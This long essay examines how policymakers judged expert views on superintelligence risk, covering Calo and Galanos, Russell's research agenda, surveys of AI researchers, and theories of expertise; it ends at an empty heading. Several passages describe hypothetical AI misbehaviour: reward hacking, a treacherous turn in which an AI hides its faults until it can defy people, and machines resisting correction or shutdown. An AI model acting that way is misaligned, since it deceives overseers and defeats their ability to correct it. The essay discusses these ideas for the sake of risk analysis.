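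Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, argued for research on controlling superintelligence without assuming that it would arrive. They compared this research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. Metzinger later put the same principle to MEPs. Leaving aside risk aversion, a $300 policy on a $300,000 house is worth buying if the chance of losing the house is above one in a thousand. Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, states more generally that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price complains that even well-qualified commentators on AI forget this.

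The rule is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the danger because it is unlikely, but it doesn't fully answer Ng's objection. An insurance policy pays out if the house burns down, whereas Ng doubted that research done in 2015 would be any use against machines built centuries later. If he was right, the research would hardly be worth funding. Owen Cotton-Barratt had admitted to MPs that for most technologies such early work is premature. So the disagreement is about how soon general AI might arrive and how much anyone could learn about controlling it beforehand. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni suggested that anything more than 25 years off could be left for later, and Russell was again among those who replied.

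Russell's favourite example of an overconfident expert is the nuclear physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. The next day, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. But this is a single case, and many technologies that experts dismissed never arrived. Szilard was also a physicist, so the story is a reason to ask more than one insider rather than to favour outsiders.

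### What Calo told policymakers

Calo used all four answers in his primer for policymakers. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, chose it as one of its winning papers, according to R Street Institute's *Privacy papers 2017*. This shows that the argument had reached people whose job was to inform officials, though it doesn't prove that any official acted on it.

Calo, a lawyer, deferred to "the mainstream AI community" on the timing of AI. He said it believed that machines able to form an intent to harm were hundreds of years away, but he cited no survey. A year earlier, Cotton-Barratt had described surveys to MPs that put human-level AI around the middle of this century.

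Elsewhere in the same primer, Calo rightly warned that a government without its own experts has to rely on "the self-interested word of private firms". Of the two practitioners whose public remarks he used against Bostrom, LeCun worked for Facebook and Brooks ran a robot company.

Calo's tone was more dismissive than his position. He accepted that if there was even a remote chance of catastrophe, "perhaps we should pay some attention", and that only time could tell who was right.

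### Galanos and the "expanding experts"

*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019), the main academic study of these years, argues that famous people with no real knowledge of AI shaped how governments saw it. This seems to contradict the view that officials deferred to practitioners. Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, used public statements in the press and government policy documents to build a chronology from 2014 to 2018. It focuses on "expanding experts", people with undoubted expertise in one field who make pronouncements about another. Galanos traces their influence into policy documents in the EU, Britain and the United States, finds that AI experts were largely absent from the debate, and recommends bringing them into policymaking.

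Musk and Hawking issued their warnings in 2014, and Bill Gates joined them in January 2015. In the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) adds that Hawking gave another warning at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, and that Bostrom had links with four institutes that study the long-run future or its dangers. Galanos also mentions official documents about AI's future, including one from the European Parliament and one from the House of Commons committee.

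Fame must have had some influence on who was heard. The Commons committee quoted Hawking on the danger of dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction, and a physicist with no public following would probably not have been given the same space. News organisations also helped prominent people get heard. According to Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts*, elite sources have gained influence as generalist reporters with little expertise have taken over more of the coverage of science and technology.

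But Galanos's finding is mostly about who got officials' attention. Practitioners featured prominently in the reports and hearings themselves. Engineers were the first witnesses MPs called, computer scientists gave the Lords their view of general AI, and the White House co-hosted workshops with universities and a society of AI researchers. Outsiders got superintelligence onto the agenda, but when officials asked how seriously to take it, they mostly accepted the practitioners' answer or gave none. Baum argued in 2016 that links between governments and AI scientists were weak, because computer science had a weaker tradition of policy work than biotechnology or nuclear engineering and because companies paid too well for experts to leave. Few AI researchers worked inside government, but officials who wanted a judgment about the distant future still relied on the ones they could invite.

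Galanos's distinction between experts and outsiders is hard to apply to Russell. In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, a later talk, Galanos objects that Hawking and Musk had "little to no AI programming knowledge". Russell had plenty, and had co-written the textbook from which many of his critics' students learned. It is reasonable to argue that he was still expanding beyond his expertise, since building AI systems is different from predicting their effects on civilisation, but so were Brooks and Ng when they made forecasts for the next few centuries. Any definition of an expert that included them and excluded Russell would have to refer to his conclusion.

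Between 2017 and 2019, Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, who could not agree on what AI is or even on whether it can be defined. Their disagreement about where the field ends makes it hard to say who is outside it.

Galanos also told a conference, in *AI hype and experts* (2019), that Bostrom's book rests on "suspicious data in terms of expertise". Bostrom's surveys and forecasts may deserve that suspicion, but his claims about goals don't rest on such data, so readers have to check their reasoning.

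### Moving the line from inside

Russell responded to the charge of science fiction by bringing the subject into computer science. The paper he wrote with Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark was the basis for the January 2015 open letter on robust and beneficial AI, which had nearly 7,000 signatures by the end of that year. Most of the priorities in the paper would have alarmed nobody. It begins with jobs, economic statistics, liability for self-driving cars, weapons and privacy, and does not discuss machines that surpass people until near the end.

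The paper divides the problem of making AI robust into four parts, each with a question an engineer might ask. For verification, the question is "Did I build the system right?" and for validity, it is "Did I build the right system?" Security is about how to keep intruders out, and control is about what to do if the system turns out to be wrong after it has started running.

A proof that a system is safe has the form

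if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ

where φ is what the designers assume about the world and ψ is what they require of the machine. The proof can be perfect and the machine still harmful, because φ may be false or ψ may be a bad requirement. Suppose ψ tells a robot vacuum cleaner to pick up as much dirt as possible. It can satisfy ψ splendidly by emptying its dirt container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again and again. No proof can show that ψ is what people really wanted, since nobody has written that down in a form a proof could use.

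This example illustrates Bostrom's problem of a badly chosen goal in a form that nobody associates with films. It comes from Russell's own textbook, as does the account of how the parts of an AI agent fit together. The paper also quotes a 1994 warning that people will not accept autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". Etzioni, who co-wrote the warning, later became a leading sceptic about superintelligence.

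In his slides, Russell argued that AI research should include controlling AI as an intrinsic part of the field, just as fusion research includes containment. He wrote that "it isn't 'Ethics of AI', it's common sense!" He listed as misconceptions the claims that machines have an IQ or that this IQ follows Moore's law, along with the belief that superintelligence is right around the corner. Tyndall had excluded the clergy from science with one definition and mechanics with another. Russell similarly excluded the excitable futurists, but he brought the problem they had made famous into the field. He also kept a place for philosophers, and predicted in one slide that teaching human values to machines would turn moral philosophy into "a major industry".

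Dario Amodei and colleagues went further in the same direction in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They acknowledged the public discussion of superintelligence but thought extreme scenarios were unnecessary and led to vague speculation. They wrote instead about accidents in machine learning, and illustrated five kinds with an imaginary cleaning robot. The last column of this table gives the closest worry in the superintelligence argument, a connection the paper mostly leaves to the reader.

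| Problem | The cleaning robot | Closest worry about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is faster | Uses up what people need in pursuit of an unrelated goal |
| Reward hacking | Switches off its vision so that it sees no mess | Tampers with its own measure of success |
| Scalable oversight | Can't ask about every object before throwing it out | Does far more than people can check |
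| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | Makes a first mistake that nobody can undo |
| Distributional shift | Uses office habits on a factory floor | Behaves well in tests and badly outside them |

The strategy worked, at least with the White House committee, which quoted the list at length in its report and was cool toward Bostrom's argument. But an official could agree with every row of the table without encountering Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which the machine hides its faults on purpose. The cleaning robot knocks over the vase in plain view, so its owner can correct it.

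### Respectability, money and status

The veteran AI researcher Nils Nilsson wrote in 2010 that AI researchers shied away from work on advanced future AI because they worried it would "risk losing our respectability". Baum, who quotes him, thinks they also had a more principled objection, that long-term AI is speculative and can't be tested. Some groups feared another AI winter more than others. According to Galanos, researchers who worked on symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic, remembered the lost funding and often criticised talk of existential risk. Those who worked on neural networks had at times avoided the name "AI", partly because they feared raising unrealistic hopes.

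Some practitioners also had commercial reasons for playing down the risk. Motherboard pointed out that Brooks, who wanted everyone to "chill", was selling a factory robot whose only function was to put people out of work. According to Slashdot's *Google's AI Boss Blasts Musk's Scare Tactics on Machine Takeover*, John Giannandrea was head of AI at Google when he called the leap to worrying about superhuman intelligence "unwarranted" in September 2017. Ng's message was less commercially convenient, since he told audiences that robots would take their jobs and accused people of using "evil AI" hype to whitewash the job losses.

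Those who warned about superintelligence also had something to gain. New institutes depended on donors who took the danger seriously, and the danger made their staff important. Practitioners could also profit from hype. Many of Galanos's interviewees admitted they often had to exaggerate a little to win funding, although they thought hype could harm their research.

These motives are real, and they are a reason to want evidence from people without them, but they don't show who was right. Calo's own record shows how easily the argument can be reversed. In 2017 he objected that the alarm came from people with no work experience in AI. In a later article in *Undark*, he objected that talk of an existential threat "only elevates the status of the people closest to AI". He thought it a distraction both times. If both objections are accepted, a warning is suspect whether it comes from outsiders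 or benefits insiders, which leaves nobody who could credibly give one.

### The precedent of nanotechnology

Something similar had happened in nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything by positioning molecules precisely. He also warned that self-replicating machines might run out of control. Chemists and materials scientists later adopted the word "nanotechnology" for work on coatings, particles and electronics. According to Baum, Cynthia Selin documented in a 2007 study how a mainstream majority of researchers pushed for attention and funding to go to this existing and near-term work at the expense of long-term, transformative nanotechnology.

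The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, led the attack on Drexler's assemblers. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction happens and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler answered that his design had no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes in living cells already build things molecule by molecule. In a December 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and can't make steel or silicon chips, and he accused Drexler of frightening children.

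Much of the AI debate follows the same lines as Smalley's dispute with Drexler, including the complaint about scaring the public and the appeal to biology as proof that the technology is possible. But Smalley named a step in Drexler's mechanism and gave a chemist's reason why it would fail, so Drexler could answer him and other chemists could judge the exchange. Ng and LeCun mostly did not make such specific objections. Nobody has built an assembler since, which is consistent with Smalley's view but doesn't prove that one is impossible. Brooks came closest to Smalley's approach in AI, with his examples of worms and Roombas, but he was arguing about how far off a superintelligent machine was. Practitioners had no comparable technical basis for predicting what such a machine would do, because nobody had one to study.

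## What surveys of AI researchers showed

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to the field. He asked, among other things, about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, most of the rest thought it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) mentions the poll as a forerunner of its own survey. Michie published almost nothing about how he ran the poll, so it is weak evidence of what the field believed. But researchers evidently disagreed about the danger long before the White House wrote about a consensus on timing and JASON wrote about what most computer scientists thought.

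### The AAAI panel, 2008 to 2009

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) produced the closest thing to a statement from the profession. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the later sceptics Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni. AAAI asked them to address the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about AI.

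*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report published by the panel's chairs in August 2009, described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group that studied these questions wanted to tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", and the chairs attributed the radical views to futurists and science-fiction authors. The report was among the most respectable sources an official could have cited for the dismissive view.

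It was not a survey, though. One society had picked all 25 members, and the chairs gave no count of who agreed. The chairs explained very little of the reasoning behind the scepticism, but they did say that progress in AI had been steady and, to many in the field, somewhat disappointing, which is a reason to expect a long wait. The sceptics still agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted technical work on how likely an intelligence explosion was.

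The statement was also soon out of date. Bart Selman, the other chair, later gave a talk on how opinion had changed. In *Intelligence Explosion*, he said the panel had felt no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist, but five years later sentiment had shifted among "a good fraction of AI researchers". He attributed the shift mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. Horvitz meanwhile set up a longer-running successor study. In his 2014 memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, he traced the study back to the panel and still described the long-term outcomes as the "more speculative" part of its work.

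### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent their questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, would exist at some point. The question on risk was "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" Respondents assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives each group's average probability for the two bad outcomes and its median estimate of the year by which such a machine would have an even chance of existing.

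| Group | Replies | Even chance by | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

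Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts saw a 31 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad result. That figure depends heavily on people at the general AI conferences, who supplied 42 percent of the replies and had attended meetings that Müller and Bostrom hosted or organised. The most-cited authors better represent the mainstream of the field, and they put the chance at 21 percent. Their average of 8 percent for existential catastrophe is still very high by the standards of any other technology.

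The most worried group, those at the general AI conferences, was made up mostly of practitioners, so the results don't divide neatly between people who build AI and people who philosophise about it. Müller and Bostrom class this group as one of two "theoretical" groups, in contrast to two "technical" ones, but they also report that the vast majority of its members did technical work. These practitioners were unusual in being committed to building general AI, and people who expect to succeed at that may find its dangers easier to imagine.

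Some people refused on principle, including Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and veteran critic of AI, who called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. If many sceptics reacted like him, the replies would make the field look more worried than it was. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, which gave no sign that non-respondents expected AI later. But three answers are too few to show much, and the comparison covered only predicted dates, not how worried people were.

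### Etzioni's one question

In March 2016, AAAI sent a poll to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long and significant work in the field, on behalf of Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) records that 80 of them (41 percent) replied. The poll included Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and the question "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never.

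Etzioni published the results on 20 September 2016, about three weeks before the White House report. The headline was that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reached that conclusion by treating anything more than 25 years away as too far off to foresee.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main objection was that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be a threat, two questions that Häggström later separated for MEPs. Russell had taken the survey himself and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted one of the best-known worriers as unworried. Bostrom thought the experts' dates in his own surveys were, if anything, too early. Dafoe and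 Russell suggested that Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That slightly overstates the result, since people can expect something without thinking it inevitable, but Etzioni's numbers support that headline better than the one he used.

They were right about the question, but Etzioni's data still show that very few eminent researchers expected superintelligence before 2041. This fits the earlier poll, in which the most-cited researchers gave even odds of human-level machines by 2050, and even odds that machines far better than people would follow within 30 years.

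In his response of 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He did not defend inferring "not a threat" from "not soon". He wrote that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and that the White House report had partly eased his concern about this.

Some advocates of the warning expected human-level machines to take even longer than the people polled did. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) put them later than AI scientists tended to, but called for research to start anyway because of the lead time.

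### What an official could have known in October 2016

On timing, "at least decades" fairly described the middle of the field but not its range. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave median dates of 2024 for a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence and 2050 for a 50 percent chance. A straight line between those points gives about 28 percent by 2036. This estimate is crude, and the poll's definition of high-level machine intelligence, doing most jobs as well as a typical person, is a lower bar than some people would set. Still, the estimate is hard to reconcile with Holdren and Smith's view that human-level machines were "very unlikely" within 20 years.

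The surveys showed no consensus on danger for officials to report. Dafoe and Russell noted that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad. Since 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers replied, at least 15 of the 100 took the possibility of a bad outcome seriously, even if the other 71 were all unworried. "On balance bad" includes many outcomes short of extinction, but a group of that size is too large to treat as a few eccentrics.

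JASON stated that most computer scientists thought the fears "at best uninformed", but no survey published by January 2017 had asked them. The statement was therefore a guess, though perhaps a good one about what they would say in conversation.

### Grace's surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran much larger surveys. The first went to researchers who had published conference papers, in 2016, but its results came out too late for the White House or the MPs to use. In the summer of 2022 her team wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 738 replied, or 17 percent. In October 2023 it wrote to researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, offering them $50 each, and 2,778 replied, or 15 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace,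 Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the two later surveys and compares them with the first.

All three surveys included a question much like Müller and Bostrom's about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence on humanity. Their definition of such intelligence was stricter, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, was 5 percent in each survey. The median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in the later two surveys.

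The 2022 and 2023 surveys also put a blunter question to randomly chosen respondents, on the chance that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, 1,321 people answered it. Their median was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records. The gap matters to anyone who wants one number for what the field thinks. Suppose ten researchers answer

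0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 percent

The median is 5 percent and the mean is 16.3 percent, almost exactly as in the survey. An official who heard only the median would not know that two of the ten put the probability of the catastrophe at 50 percent or more. In the real survey, 47 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent.

Wording also affected the answers. Other respondents got a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment that results from people's inability to control advanced AI. A narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it, yet 51 percent of this group gave it at least 10 percent, a larger share than for the broader question. The difference is small enough to be partly chance. Wording affected forecasts of dates much more. In 2023 the combined forecast gave an even chance of machines that beat people at every task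 by 2047, and of machines that beat them at every occupation by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. The difference between 5 and 10 percent is not reliable in answers like these. The finding that large numbers of researchers did not put the risk near zero is more reliable, because it held across four differently worded questions.

In 2023, 55 percent of the same researchers attributed concerns about future risks from AI "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. So JASON may have described the mood of the field quite well. But a researcher can think that most public fears come from films and still put the chance of catastrophe at one in twenty.

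Grace's team also summarised Russell's version of the argument, in which a very capable machine does what people literally told it to do rather than what they meant. In 2023, 54 percent of respondents called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. This was close to Ng's position, which is respectable, but people who hold it accept the danger and dispute only when to start working on it. Support for more safety research in general grew from 49 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023.

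### The people who did not answer

With a response rate of 15 percent, five out of six researchers are missing. If everyone who stayed silent gave extinction less than a 10 percent chance, then the share of the whole group who gave it at least 10 percent would be

0.15 × 0.47 ≈ 0.07

or 7 percent. If they all gave it more, the share would be 92 percent. The truth is surely nowhere near either end, but the survey alone can't prove that.

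Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who had sat on the 2009 panel, was one of those who declined. He told *Scientific American*, in "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. However, Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague about the subject, found that most groups responded at similar rates, and noted that only about 10 percent of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities of an extremely bad outcome. The survey doesn't show whether thinking about the risks makes people worry, as the worried can argue, or whether worried people choose to think about them, as sceptics can.

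Results from a strongly self-selected sample look quite different. Before a Harvard event on existential risk, the organisers asked their audience nearly the same question, and the median answer was around 50 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

Other teams got lower and higher numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others, in which 524 of 2,652 machine-learning authors replied and gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 2 percent. Only about 5 percent of the computational linguists contacted for a 2022 survey replied, and 36 percent of those who did agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

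### Newer surveys and why experts disagree

A University College London survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), produced very different results. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 replies. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey, while the analysed replies come to about 4 percent of those emailed. In answer to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent named existential risk, compared with 11 percent for malicious use and 9 percent for misinformation. The team concludes that AI researchers see AI as a normal technology, and it criticises Grace's surveys for treating researchers as forecasters and for framing the subject around extinction.

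The criticism is partly fair, since people who are asked for a probability of extinction will supply one even if they never think about it. But asking for "one thing" also shapes the answers. A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction and is certain that AI will spread lies could easily answer "misinformation". The team also put worries about "alignment and control" in a separate category, with another 4 percent, although loss of control is the core of the superintelligence argument. The result is good evidence that most researchers worry most about something other than extinction, but it does not show that they think the risk is negligible. It would have supported officials who wanted to spend most of their time on present harms.

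For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, about 10 percent, mostly from academics. The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought people could always switch it off, and considered catastrophic risks overstated. The other expected advanced AI to behave like an agent with a drive to preserve itself. Many respondents held some views from each cluster. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20 percent agreed with both.

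In Field's survey, 63 percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, which is the survey's most awkward result for anyone who defers to practitioners. Instrumental convergence is the step in Bostrom's argument that explains why a machine might resist correction, and the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with ideas of this kind. The sample is small, some of it came from a safety fellowship, and people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. A researcher could also reject the idea without knowing its name. Still, the result suggests that many practitioners who dismissed the argument, like the engineers before the Commons committee, had never properly encountered it.

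Two more recent sources show more alarm, though they don't measure the same thing. In late 2025, 272 AI experts took part in a three-round study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changed. Those estimates are higher than Grace's 5 percent, but "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is far short of extinction. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. The petition doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagreed.

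*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, Grace's team had asked researchers a similar question, about what pace of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 35 percent chose a pace slower than the current one.

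## What engineering skill does and does not qualify a person to judge

An official could learn from surveys what AI researchers believed about superintelligence, but not whether to believe them. Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists had been studying how outsiders should choose between experts well before governments took up the subject. Their work suggests that "should we trust the people who build AI?" was too broad a question, because the same person can be a reliable judge of one step in the argument and no better than anyone else at judging the next.

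### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree when she has no opinion of her own that she trusts. He lists five things she can look at: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, the experts' credentials and ratings, their interests and biases, and their track records.

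Goldman calls an expert's statements exoteric if a novice can check them and esoteric if she can't. Much of the superintelligence argument is exoteric. An official needs no training in computer science to follow the reasoning that a machine whose goal is to calculate pi will get further if it stays switched on. Claims about how steeply the difficulty of further improvement will rise as systems get better are esoteric, so an official has to take someone's word for them.

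Arguments can also help a novice who cannot judge them. If one expert answers every objection and her opponent does not, the novice can infer that she probably knows more. The people who thought superintelligence dangerous did fairly well by this test. Häggström answered each of Bentley's three laws, while Etzioni did not defend his inference from "not soon" to "not a threat" when Dafoe and Russell challenged it. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may only show skill at debating, which philosophers practice more than engineers do.

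Counting heads seems safer, and JASON more or less did so when it reported the opinion of most computer scientists. Goldman uses probability theory to show why it can mislead. Let H be the claim that the risk is negligible, and suppose an expert, X, believes H. How far this should move a novice depends on the ratio

P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)

where P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. If a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the novice multiplies by a further ratio:

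P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)

If one expert simply copies another, he is as likely to agree when a claim is false as when it is true, so his agreement multiplies the odds by 1 and adds no evidence. Suppose each expert who studies the question is four times as likely to believe the claim if it is true as if it is false. If five experts study it separately and all believe it, the odds in its favour are multiplied by 4⁵, or 1,024. If one studies it and the other four copy him, the odds are multiplied by only 4.

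Goldman thinks a novice can often presume that scientists are partly independent, since they criticise one another's work. That was surely true of AI researchers on the progress of machine learning. Their independence is doubtful on the danger of superintelligence, because most respondents in Field's later survey did not know what instrumental convergence was, and people can't have checked for themselves an argument they haven't encountered. Their opinions on the danger therefore count for less as independent evidence, as do those of anyone who read Bostrom's book and repeated its conclusion.

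Credentials help even less in judging superintelligence risk. Nobody awarded degrees in superintelligence, and a degree in AI certifies only that someone has mastered the methods AI researchers consider fundamental.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because a claim that only experts can assess now may later become one that anyone can check. His example is a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people can say today whether it will happen, but on the day anyone there will be able to see for themselves. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right evidently knows something, even if a novice can't tell how. In 2016 no claim about the behaviour of a superintelligent machine had become checkable in this way, so the only track records officials could examine were those of practitioners and futurists on nearer questions.

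### Sheep farmers and specialists

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans start from the problem that politicians often have to decide before scientists agree. They look for a principled way to decide whose knowledge should count in the meantime. They distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough skill to add to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do. They drew the distinction from their own work, since a sociologist who studies physicists has to learn to discuss physics without being able to do it.

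Collins and Evans take their main case from Brian Wynne's study of the Cumbrian hills in northern England after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated them. Government scientists told the local sheep farmers what to do and were reluctant to take their advice. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how hill sheep live and how rainwater behaves on the fells, and they had farmed near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant for decades. Collins and Evans credit the farmers with contributory expertise that in some respects exceeded the scientists'.

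Collins and Evans are much stricter about scientists who comment on other people's specialisms. They write that such scientists have "nothing special to offer" and should count as ordinary citizens. By that standard, Hawking had no special authority on AI. Most AI practitioners may also have had none on superintelligence risk, if that is a specialism of its own. Collins and Evans define the core of a field as the small group who have done experiments or worked on theories directly relevant to the dispute. In 2016 that core included the few people, such as Stuart Armstrong and Dario Amodei, who had published technical work on how a machine might resist interruption or cheat its own reward, but not someone who had spent a career on computer vision.

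A practitioner could object that superintelligence risk was not a specialism, only speculation by self-appointed experts. Collins and Evans admit astronomers and exclude astrologers, but they concede that they have "almost nothing to say" about how to choose between fields, and the boundary work over superintelligence was about that choice. Their theory therefore helps an official only after she has decided that the field is a real subject of expertise.

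Collins and Evans are more helpful on how to combine two kinds of knowledge. Only one group has to learn the other's language, and that group is then responsible for combining the knowledge. If neither has learned the other's language, someone fluent in both can translate. They suggest that a scientist from Greenpeace might have done this for the Cumbrian farmers. At the Commons hearing in May 2016, a translator could have explained to the engineers that the machine Bostrom described was not the one in *Terminator*, and MPs would then have learned what four well-qualified people thought of his actual argument.

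Collins and Evans also describe "referred" expertise, which might apply to JASON. The managers of a large project to detect gravitational waves could not do most of the science they coordinated, but they had contributed to related science and knew what such work involves. JASON's eminent physicists were in a similar position when they assessed AI for the Pentagon. Such experience helps a person judge whether a research programme is sound. Collins and Evans warn against relying on it for more than that, because scientists usually learn about distant fields from simplified accounts.

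### When experience makes judgement reliable

Psychologists long disagreed about whether experts are any good. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) explains that they had been studying different experts. Those who studied decisions looked mostly at people such as clinical psychologists, who judge behaviour and tend to do badly, while those who studied thinking looked at people such as physicists, who tend to do well. How well experts perform depends on the task. Shanteau found evidence of real expertise in groups including astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and chess masters, and poor performance in groups including stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts.

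Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors in intuition, expected to disagree with Gary Klein, who studied firefighters with excellent intuition. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although they couldn't at first explain how. A stock picker may have just as much experience, but the stock market doesn't offer reliable cues to learn from.

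Shanteau put nurses, doctors and auditors on both of his lists, because they were good at some parts of their work and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm among experts. For example, an auditor may be very good with figures such as unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

An AI engineer who adjusts a neural network may find out within hours whether the change worked, and after some years she will have good instincts about such changes, but she gets no feedback on how a machine far more capable than herself would behave. Auditors who are practiced at finding honest mistakes may not be much better at finding fraud. Engineers may have the same problem, because in Bostrom's treacherous turn an AI deceives people by behaving well until it is strong enough to defy them. An engineer's confidence isn't a good guide either,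 because Kahneman and Klein found that people can't reliably tell their sound intuitions from their unsound ones. An engineer who feels sure that people could always unplug a dangerous machine may be relying on years of experience with machines that had no incentive to prevent it.

These conditions apply to intuition, though, and people can also get something right the first time by working it out. Goldman's example is the moon landing. Indefinitely many sequences of steps would have failed to put a spacecraft on the moon, and engineers found one that worked without being able to practise the whole thing first. They had tested the parts and had a reliable theory of how the parts would behave together. AI engineers in 2016 had no comparable theory for systems that learn. Nick Jennings told MPs that nobody really knew how to prove that an adaptive system would stay safe.

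### Six questions and one sum

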